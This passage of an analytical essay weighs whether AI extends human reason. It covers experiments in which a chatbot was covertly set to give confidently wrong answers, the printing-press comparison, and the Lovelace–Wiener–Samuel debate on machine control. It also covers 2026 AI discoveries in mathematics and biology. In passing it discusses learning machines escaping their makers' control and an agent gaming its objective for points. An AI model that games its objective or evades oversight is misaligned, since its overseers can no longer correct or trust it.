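Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested judgement more directly by giving people an assistant that was often wrong. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, with a confident explanation, to others.

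In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People who had it scored 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They were also more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), even though about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from handing a well-defined subtask to a device while continuing to think about the problem.

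People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer about 80 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because it gave the answer that tempts people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a fairer measure. Averaged across the two kinds of puzzle, people with the chatbot scored about 51 per cent, a little above people alone and roughly level with the chatbot. They were also considerably more confident than they should have been.

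The task was narrow. In ordinary use a chatbot would not be wrong half the time on simple puzzles, and people might be more careful with a question they cared about. Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". But expertise may not be enough protection. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

Shaw and Nave also describe AI as "a co-agent in reasoning" and not just a tool or an extension. Their experiments do not support that description. The chatbot answered only when people asked, and no group received the same wrong answers from a book or another person, though people might have copied those just as readily.

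### Designs that change the result

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 64.2 per cent on a puzzle they did without it. Such feedback is also hard to give outside an experiment, because someone must already know the right answer.

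Withholding the answer is more practical, at least in teaching. The tutor in the Turkish experiment used the same model as the ordinary chatbot, but its design removed nearly all of the harm, though it did not raise test scores above those of pupils who had practised alone. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, had a more positive result with 274 people learning algebra and statistics. Those given hints written by ChatGPT learned significantly more than those given no help, and about as much as those given hints written by human tutors. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning when its design prevents it from giving answers.

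A newer model does not seem to substitute for better design. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although the versions it mentions, 3.5 and 4, are now old. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, having the AI explain its suggestions or show how confident it was also made no significant difference. They recommend giving the AI only the parts of a task that it does better than people, but just three of their experiments had tried this, with inconclusive results. Sánchez proposes that doctors form their own hypotheses before they consult the system and then investigate any disagreement. This is plausible, since they would have something to compare the system's answer with, but he presents it as a framework rather than a tested finding.

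### Which uses extend reason

AI most clearly extends human reason when someone who already knows the task uses it to catch what she would miss. People who classified birds with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, so they must have accepted some of its suggestions and rejected others. AI probably extends the reasoning of mammogram readers too, though the Swedish trial did not test whether they keep their skill. Hints like the tutor chatbot's, which leave the student to do the step herself, also extend her reasoning, but there is better evidence that they protect learning than that they improve it.

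A chatbot that gives a learner the answers does not extend her reason, however many practice problems she gets through. A chatbot also doesn't extend people's reason if they accept its answers without thinking, even when the answers are right. Accepting them can still be sensible. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. On the written cases, a patient would have done better with GPT-4's diagnosis than with one from the average doctor who had access to it.

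All of these experiments involved fairly short exchanges, in which people could have read everything the AI gave them. None had people supervise an AI agent through a week of work.

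## Is AI comparable to the printing press?

Experiments on AI and reasoning follow individuals for a few hours or months, but earlier technologies for handling knowledge changed whole societies over generations. To judge whether AI could do the same, writers often compare it with the printing press, which Johannes Gutenberg developed in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. The comparison describes what AI is today, so it cannot establish that AI will stay under human control as presses did, although some people use it to predict this. It also depends on what effects print had, which historians dispute.

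### What print did

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that print transformed culture in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). By "agent" she meant a cause, not something with goals. Marshall McLuhan and others had made that case earlier, but according to Vassar College she was the first historian to document the change on a large scale. In an article, Eisenstein dated the change from the spread of presses to Europe's major cities, since Gutenberg's invention could have little effect until many printers used it.

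Eisenstein's central idea was fixity. A scribe who copies an astronomical table by hand makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies them and adds more, so a text tends to get worse as it spreads. A printer produces hundreds of matching copies, so scholars in different cities can find errors in the same table and send in corrections to improve the next edition. In a passage reproduced on the website A Working Library, Eisenstein observed that sixteenth-century scholars first matched the achievements of the Hellenistic world and soon surpassed them, because new work stayed available for others to correct and refine. She concluded that "typographical fixity is a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning."

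Adrian Johns attacked Eisenstein's thesis in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Peter Stallybrass summarises Johns as arguing that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts, and that printers often sold small runs to narrow groups of readers. Johns argued that readers came to trust print because people and institutions worked to make it trustworthy. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein. A weaker version of the thesis can survive, in which the press made it cheap to produce many similar copies, but people still had to find the errors and decide which books to believe.

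Print could spread and preserve falsehoods as well as learning. In 1487 the Dominican friar Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("The Hammer of Witches"), a manual that presented witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. To make the book look authoritative, he included an endorsement from Cologne's theologians and a papal decree against witchcraft. Printers in nine cities had produced 28 editions by 1650. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

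Sociologists have tested whether the book contributed to this. They recorded whether and when each of 553 Central European cities held its first witch trial, and how many editions of the *Malleus* had appeared in the previous ten years. They accounted for trials in other cities, trade links, religious wars, the weather and how each city governed itself. When the number of recent editions rose from its average of about one to nearly three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by about 30 per cent. Trials in nearby cities also made a first trial more likely.

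This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The count of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so anything else that changed over the same years could have produced the pattern. Cities close to where the book was printed were no more likely to start trials than distant ones, although books travel. Printers may also have been meeting an existing demand for persecution, although only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus* held trials. Kramer's use of endorsements fits Johns's argument that trust in print had to come from people and institutions, and it shows that such backing can give a book authority it does not deserve.

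Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, identified 205 European cities, out of 1,811, where printers had set up presses by 1500, and compared their growth with that of similar cities. He used population as a sign of prosperity because income records for individual cities are scarce. The printing cities had grown no faster than the others in the century before 1500, but between 1500 and 1600 they grew about 20 percentage points more.

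Printers might have picked cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to account for this. For decades, few people outside Gutenberg's circle and its apprentices knew how to combine lead, tin and antimony into good metal type, so presses spread outwards from Mainz and nearby cities were more likely to get one. Distance from Mainz predicted a city's growth only after printing began. This method, called an instrumental variable, uses only the differences in adoption that come from location, and it gives a much larger advantage of 78 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error half its size.

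Most of the gain went to port cities. In other cities, the advantage was small and could be due to chance. Dittmar attributes this to printed manuals that taught merchants arithmetic and bookkeeping, skills that were most valuable where cheap sea transport made long-distance trade possible. If he is right, the effect of a press depended heavily on what people nearby could do with the knowledge it spread. The overall benefit is also somewhat uncertain. Cities of the time grew by attracting migrants, so part of the gain may have been other places' loss, though he argues that presses did not slow the growth of cities without them. Economists who looked for an effect of print on economy-wide productivity have found none.

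### A summary of what other people have written

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans extend the comparison beyond print. They argue that large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and democracies as well as books and libraries. In their view, a model is a cultural technology because it gives people access to what others have written, and a social technology because it reorganises that information on a large scale, as a market or a government department does. This claim is about what models are and does not depend on their effects. Steam power, for example, had enormous social effects without being either kind of technology.

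Modern societies are too complicated for anyone to understand fully, so people rely on descriptions that keep only some features. Researchers who study complex systems call such a description a coarse-graining. It is "lossy" if nobody can reconstruct the original from it. Market prices, census categories and language models are all lossy summaries, though they are produced in different ways.

Suppose frost destroys part of Brazil's coffee crop. Exporters have fewer beans to sell, roasters bid against one another, and the price goes up. A café owner in Leeds sees the new price and orders less. She has adjusted to the frost without hearing about it, which is the advantage of prices that the economist Friedrich Hayek described. But she cannot tell from the price whether the cause was a frost or a dock strike. The price also leaves out costs that fall on other people, such as the harm from carbon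 emitted in shipping the beans.

A census official loses different information. Suppose a woman keeps goats, sells cheese at the market and cleans offices in winter. The form has room for one occupation, so the official records her as a farm worker. A ministry can add up such entries to find out how many farm workers live in each district, which it could never do by reading everyone's life story, but the total leaves out her winter job. If the ministry then offers grants to farm workers, people like her have a reason to describe themselves that way, and the category starts to change the society that officials wanted to measure.

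A language model is a lossy summary of its training text, an enormous collection of letters, manuals, novels and online posts. It can reproduce some passages word for word, but mostly it retains what many texts have in common, such as how job applications tend to open. When someone asks it for an application letter, it produces a new one that follows these patterns. Farrell and colleagues describe the applicant as entering a relationship, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants. A model tends to lose what was rare in the text, so it is less accurate in unusual or new situations than in common ones.

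*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explains the same process in statistical terms. A user's request narrows the range of likely continuations, and the model draws a sample from that range. If nobody has ever written that exact request, the model treats it as similar to passages in the training text and ignores the differences. This is why the model can respond sensibly to something new, and part of why it is lossy. Shalizi thinks that fearing such a system will grow into an uncontrollable intelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue.

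A chatbot samples its answers, so it lacks the fixity that Eisenstein valued in print and in this respect is more like a careless scribe than a press. Two people who ask the same question may get different answers, and the company may replace the model next month. A reader who finds an error in an encyclopedia can write to the publisher about a page that other readers also have, but when a user corrects a chatbot's answer, the next person may still get the same mistake or a new one.

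Shalizi does expect that models could make people smarter, which is close to the idea that AI extends human reason. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with her, and intellect, the shared stock of methods and conventions that anyone can learn. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn to use it. Models have absorbed nearly all the standard forms of writing, from the contract to the scientific paper, and can make them available to anyone. Shalizi also notes that people usually learn such forms by practising them, and that the purpose of the exercise is to teach the learner rather than to produce an essay. The Turkish pupils may have missed this learning when an ordinary chatbot gave them the answers.

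Shalizi also tells a story about Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI. In January 1956 they had written a program that proved theorems in logic but were still waiting for a computer to run it on. So they gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with the instructions for one part of the program. The group proved the theorems by following the cards. For Shalizi, this shows how hard it can be to tell a social organisation from an information-processing system.

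The story also counts against another of his claims, that language models do not reason or plan. The group in the room produced a proof without anyone having to understand it. So a system can do something that looks very like reasoning through steps that involve no reasoning. Language models work by predicting one token after another, but that does not settle whether the whole system can reason.

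### What the comparison predicts

If models are lossy summaries, they will have blind spots, which people who rely on them will tend to share. Farrell and colleagues give the example that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks had reduced the economy to a few key variables, which made it look stable, and paid little attention to the dangers building up in the housing market. A government that relied on a model to summarise letters from the public could make a similar mistake, because a single letter reporting a new problem is the kind of text a model handles worst.

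A summary can also shift power from one group to another without anyone telling a lie. The historian William Cronon has described how traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought grain from farmers, then mixed poorer grain with just enough good grain to earn a higher grade. The farmers knew they were losing money but had trouble explaining how a system that seemed purely technical was cheating them.

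Farrell and colleagues expect similar conflicts over AI. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side gains when the other gets less. A single company can own a model that draws on the work of millions of writers, which puts the writers in a weak position. Farrell and colleagues are less sure whether models will make culture more uniform. Models tend to reproduce what is common, which favors uniformity, but developers could build groups of models with different perspectives and have them debate one another.

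These effects do not depend on AI having goals, and Farrell and colleagues think they could be as large as those of print or markets, though they do not claim to know. They point out that earlier societies developed institutions to limit the damage, including editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and financial regulators for markets. People had to campaign for these institutions and keep revising them. Johns similarly said that people had to work to establish trust in printed books, so this part of the comparison with print holds even if Eisenstein was wrong about fixity.

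### Composing and choosing

Harari rejects the comparison because a press cannot write a book or choose which books to print. These are separate objections. A language model composes text, but this does not show that the model chooses anything.

He is plainly right that a press cannot compose text. Kramer had to write the *Malleus* before anyone could print it, whereas a model can produce a new pamphlet for each person who asks. The comparison with markets partly answers him, because a market price is also something new that no single person created, and it emerges from what millions of people know and want. But a price is only a number, and people respond differently to the arguments, threats and working programs that a model can produce.

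The comparison is harder to apply to choice, because an AI agent can decide what to do after each step and a printing press cannot decide what to print next. A system can shape people's lives without being an agent, as markets and bureaucracies do when they produce results that nobody chose. But markets and bureaucracies work through people, and a clerk who receives a monstrous order can refuse it. When an AI agent spends an hour repairing software, there may be no person involved between the request and the final report.

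Farrell and colleagues reply that people have always pictured large, impersonal systems as characters. People speak of what the market wants, and they pass on knowledge through fictional figures such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Farrell and colleagues see the chatbot as a successor to these figures. Shalizi adds that telling a model to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Both points explain why people might mistake a model for an agent, but neither shows that it isn't one. The distinction between acting and producing text about acting also matters less when the text is a command. If a model writes a command to delete a file and a program runs it, the file is deleted whether or not the model intended that.

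Post-training raises a further difficulty. "A summary of human writing" describes a model well after pretraining, but developers now also reward the model for completing tasks. For example, they can test the code it writes automatically and reward it when the code works, regardless of how closely the code resembles what people have written. Farrell and colleagues mention training on human ratings, and count the raters as another group whose knowledge the model draws on. That is reasonable for ratings, but an automated test checks the result without using anyone's opinion of it.

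Shalizi grants part of this in a footnote. He writes that developers need not match the patterns of the training text, and that training on human feedback is to some extent an attempt to depart from them. A model trained to succeed at tasks still starts from human writing, but "summary" no longer describes everything it has learned. Such training does not show that the model has beliefs or desires.

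Gopnik and her fellow psychologists Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy had earlier argued for treating models as cultural technologies. They said that models can pass on what people already know, but that their capacity for useful innovation is sharply limited because they learn from text and have no direct contact with the world. A child who is unsure how a toy works can press a button, see what happens and change her mind. Farrell summarises the argument in an essay excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), a post on the blog New Savanna. The argument dates from the first years of chatbots, and Farrell acknowledged in August 2025 that models had since improved on various measures.

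The reason Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik gave for these limits, lack of contact with the world, is still useful because it indicates where the limits should weaken. It applies fully to a model that only returns text, but less to an AI agent that can test its own code and try again. Success by such an agent would show that contact with the world is a matter of degree and that developers can increase it. It would not show that a system can learn as a child does, because a computer's file system is a small and tidy part of the world.

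Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems are possible. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not form pictures of the world, revise them and invent new goals, as human brains do. In March 2025 they thought that all existing systems were "very far" from this, and that making models larger would not turn them into agents. Later systems could make the first claim out of date. The second is a prediction about size alone, so it could be correct and still have little bearing on models that developers have also trained on tasks and connected to other software.

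They also recommend that public debate turn from superintelligent agents to who gains and who loses from the models people already use. Those effects are worth studying whatever happens later. But their own concession means that superintelligent agents, though a more distant possibility, are not a confused idea, and a society can prepare for both.

### How fast AI spreads

How fast a technology spreads does not show whether it is a tool, an agent or an extension of human reason, because any of these could spread quickly or slowly.

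Print spread slowly by modern standards. Fifty years after Gutenberg, only 11 per cent of the cities in Dittmar's data had a press, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had none. The method for making type remained a trade secret, and the first known manual on it appeared only in 1540. A printer who could not make his own type had to spend as much on equipment as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and transporting them about 360 kilometres could add 20 per cent to their price. By contrast, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can start using a chatbot within minutes.

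Starting to use a technology is only the first stage. According to Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to take a long time to learn to use AI properly, as they did with electricity and computers, because organisations have to change first. Air traffic control still depends partly on mid-twentieth-century technology because rebuilding procedures around anything newer is so hard.

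Electricity was slow to bring large gains because factories had been built around steam power. One large steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines, which had to stand within reach of the belts. An owner who replaced the engine with a single electric motor gained little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the work. Owners needed new buildings, new wiring and workers with different skills to do this, and many waited until their old equipment wore out.

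Farrell's own explanation is more political. He argues that new technologies require changes in how people work and who has power over whom. People fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit, and better machines don't end those fights.

Some of the evidence on AI fits this account. The doctors who gained so little from GPT-4 on written cases had the technology but no way of working that made good use of it. But some of Clark's colleagues at Anthropic changed how they worked while he was on leave. They work for the company that makes the product, and programmers can test code immediately, so other workplaces will probably take longer to change.

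Someone who regards AI as an agent can object that electricity could not help redesign a factory, whereas an AI agent might write the new software, train the staff and rearrange the work itself. That would remove some of the delays that held back earlier technologies. The agent could not so easily remove the need for a regulator's approval or settle a dispute over who loses a job. The example of electricity is therefore better evidence that whole economies will change slowly than that any particular office will change slowly.

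The speed of a technology matters most for the institutions that Farrell and colleagues describe, because a society needs time to build them. But even when a technology spreads slowly, these institutions can take longer to develop. Europe's courts were still trying people for witchcraft more than two centuries after Kramer published his manual.

The table compares the press with current AI systems on the features that have come up in the argument.

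| Feature | Printing press | Language models and AI agents | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Makes many similar copies of one text | Give wide access to existing knowledge, but answers vary | Yes for access, no for fixity |
| Recombining | Puts many books within reach of a reader, who combines them | Combine patterns from many texts on request | Partly; markets and bureaucracies are closer |
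| Composing | None; an author writes the text | Produce text that nobody has written | No |
| Deciding | None; people choose what to print | Chatbots answer requests; AI agents also select steps | Loosely for chatbots, not for AI agents |
| Speed of spread | Reached 11 per cent of cities in Dittmar's data in about fifty years | People can start at once; organisations take longer to change | No for first use, probably yes for reorganising work |
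| Institutions | Editors, peer review and libel law, after long effort | Still taking shape | Yes; people have to build them |

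## Do computers only do what people order?

Harari objected to the comparison with print because a press can neither compose nor choose. According to an old argument, a computer can't really do so either, because it carries out human instructions and whatever it produces is indirectly human thought. The argument describes all computers, whatever their software. People also use it to predict that machines will stay under their makers' control, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

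### Lovelace and Turing

Ada Lovelace gave the argument its best-known form in 1843, in the long notes she added to her translation of an article by the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea. The article described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In the last note, published in Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow an analysis but not anticipate new truths.

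Lovelace added a qualification that people seldom repeat. People would have to rearrange the truths and formulas of mathematics for the engine, and in doing so they would see the subject in a new light. She was describing something close to an extension of reason, because the engine could advance science indirectly through what people learned while preparing its work.

The British mathematician Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that machines often surprised him. He thought people denied this because they assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But someone can know all the rules of chess without knowing whether White can always force a win. Similarly, a programmer can know every line of a program and still have to run it to find out what it will do.

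Turing also doubted that people meet the standard of originality that the argument sets for machines. A person's original work may come from what a teacher taught them, or from following well-known general principles. If a machine's output counts as someone else's thought for that reason, so does much of what people call their own thinking.

Turing's other answer was to propose machines that learn. Engineers could build a simple machine, like a child's mind, and teach it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often know very little about what was happening inside it. Turing compared an ordinary machine to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor, too small to sustain a reaction. An idea put into the machine causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing, and he asked whether a machine could be made to respond to ideas that way.

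### The checkers program that beat its author

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). He gave it the rules, a general sense of direction and an incomplete list of features of the board that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad for the player. In 1959 Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of machine play. Its play was still far from perfect, but according to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work left a false impression that checkers was a solved game.

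Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew a much broader conclusion from such programs. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He thought people were wrong to infer from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

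One of his examples was a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum output. The factory may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game do not match what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. His argument runs roughly as follows:

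1. A learning machine changes its own policy, so its designer does not understand many of the steps that lead to its actions.
2. It can act faster than people can understand and correct it.
3. The purpose that people put into it may be a poor copy of what they want.
4. So it may pursue that purpose with disastrous results before people know that they should stop it.

Samuel answered him in *Science* that September. In a passage that the website Today in Science History reproduces, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". His argument can be set out in the same way:

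1. A machine does nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Any intentions it seems to have are therefore the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified.
3. So the machine has no will of its own, and apart from occasional malfunctions nothing comes out that nobody put in.

Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must believe in magic, or else believe that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

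Wiener and Samuel could both be right about most of this, because Wiener's argument does not require a machine with a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. When Wiener compared machines to magic, he chose old stories in which magic is dangerous because it grants wishes literally. In one, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Samuel refuted the idea that a machine has wishes of its own, but that does not answer the bottle factory example.

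Samuel's argument is weakest where it claims that whatever follows from a programmer's intentions is also intended. The owner intended maximum output, which led to a warehouse full of bottles, but he did not intend to go bankrupt. Samuel's choice between magic and the illusion of human will is also too narrow. Someone could hold that the brain is a physical mechanism and that people still have wills, in which case being mechanical does not rule out having a will.

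Wiener went too far in the other direction when he concluded that checkers programs "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel could not predict his program's moves, but it only played checkers, and he could switch it off whenever he liked. An unpredictable machine becomes hard to control only if it is also fast or has effects that people cannot easily reverse. Wiener named both conditions when he discussed the purposes people give machines.

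Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". This was fair for the computers of the time, but programmers had written most of the software on them by hand, so twenty years without disaster were only a weak test of a warning about machines that learn.

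### What training changes

People fixed how much each feature of the board counted in the simplest game-playing machines that Wiener described. Samuel let the learning procedure set these weights but chose most of the features himself. The developers of a large language model choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, but they don't choose the features or set their weights, and nobody writes the rule that produces a particular answer.

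Samuel could reply, correctly, that people wrote the training software and that the computer carries out every step of it, but this no longer supports Lovelace's claim. She said the engine could do only what people "know how to order", and nobody knows how to write instructions for recognising sarcasm. Developers know how to order a training run that may produce a system that recognises it, but their instructions don't contain the method that system uses.

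Programmers gave orders of this kind long before language models. A route planner, for example, also finds an answer its programmer did not know. But its programmer can define the shortest route exactly and prove that the method will find it. The developers of a trained model can usually only check its results on examples, and a model can score well on these after learning something other than what they wanted. The boat that circled for points had followed its objective.

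Training also changes whose thought goes into the machine. In Lovelace's day, the people who supplied the ideas were more or less the people who gave the orders. A language model's output depends heavily on the work of millions of writers who ordered nothing and may not know that a company used their writing. The output could be an indirect form of human thought without being anything that a person ordered.

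The old argument treats three questions as one: who caused an output, who could have foreseen it and who intended it. When a payroll program calculates a wage correctly, the answers are much the same, because its programmer and the clerk who runs it caused, expected and wanted the result. Samuel caused each of his program's moves, in the sense that none would have happened without his work. He could foresee that the program would play fairly well, but not which move it would make next. He wanted it to win but did not intend any particular move.

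Even if people caused everything a computer does, they may not have foreseen or intended it, and foresight is one of the usual conditions for blame. It is also wrong to infer that the machine intended an output just because no person did. No person intends the number a roulette ball lands on, but the wheel doesn't intend it either.

### Proofs that nobody had

Lovelace's remark about new truths is easiest to test in mathematics, where experts can often establish whether anyone has solved a problem before, though they need to check carefully. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten previously unsolved problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The problems were among the many hundreds posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website that catalogues them, objected that the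 model had found solutions already in the literature. Finding them was useful, but it fits Lovelace's description of the engine's task as "making available what we are already acquainted with".

Bloom later helped the research organisation Epoch AI to build a stricter test. He chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has a collection of older mathematics papers but no internet access or human guidance.

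Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave the first results on 1 September. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and changed some of the software around it. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

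The fixed conditions matter because companies have usually announced their successes without disclosing how often they failed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who makes this point and adds that skilled users may have steered earlier models towards a solution. Epoch's rules exclude such steering. The low score may understate what Astra can do, since writing a proof in Lean can be far harder than finding it. An earlier 18-page proof from OpenAI took 1.2 million lines of Lean.

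Many people contributed to Astra's proofs, including OpenAI's developers, Epoch's staff and generations of mathematicians. But none of them could have foreseen which problems it would solve. Its results varied even on the same problem, and it settled one in two of four attempts and another in one of three. Epoch wanted an answer either way, so nobody intended Astra to disprove problem 74, let alone with the counterexample it found. In the sense that it reached truths no person knew, Astra did what Lovelace thought the engine could not do.

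Lovelace's defenders can still argue that the proofs only recombine human ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that this is possible, and say that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from repackaged work. But they add that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may yield to a small change in a known method. If recombined ideas are only the thought of the people who supplied them, then many mathematicians have also been repeating their predecessors. Turing made a similar point when he wrote that no one can be certain their original work did not simply grow from what they were taught.

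Later results are larger and harder to judge. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released together on 6 October, all by a model it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and spread to two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more.

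Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worried about errors in those without a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and that Lean had verified only one. Even a verified proof needs a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and to decide whether the result matters.

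People may have done less at the start of the process than at the end. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model poses its own problems, but OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If they are right, the model has taken over choosing the questions, which Leibniz's plan left to people. OpenAI would still have chosen the purpose, since it set the model to work on mathematics.

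### Who discovered the enzymes?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a previously unknown system of molecules, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the system resembles CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that biologists adapted for editing genes, and nobody yet knows what it does. Anthropic's researchers had told AI agents to search databases of billions of gene sequences, but did not publish their exact prompts.

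Earlier studies had already identified the central enzyme, which copies RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into DNA. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that Anthropic claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system around the enzyme, which included an array of repeating DNA sequences and another protein.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying these enzymes for four years, and had found more than a year earlier the parts that Anthropic credited to Claude. They had not published the work, but they had used Claude regularly for three years, for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*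 adds that he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and analysed the same experimental data from 2022 that Anthropic's agents used.

Mestre feared that Anthropic had trained later models on what he shared. The company denied this in a statement quoted in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026). It said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. The argument was still going on in October, when Hunt (2026) covered it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

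Mestre's claim to have been first and his worry that Claude may have been trained on his work need different evidence. Dated drafts and laboratory records could show that his group had the result earlier, even if Claude later reached it independently. An outsider would have to examine Anthropic's training data to find out whether his work reached the model. Similar findings are weak evidence of copying, because two groups studying the same data can notice the same pattern.

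OpenAI faces a similar complaint. In September it published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. The company said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement objecting that the company had rushed the announcement, leaving no time to write up the work properly or cite earlier research.

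If Mestre's suspicion is correct, the enzyme discovery came indirectly from his own thinking, though he never ordered the search. If Anthropic is correct, its agents found a pattern in the data that its scientists had not known to look for. In either case, the scientists who ordered the search deserve credit for choosing a promising one and checking the results, but they did not supply the finding.

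## What makes a system an agent?

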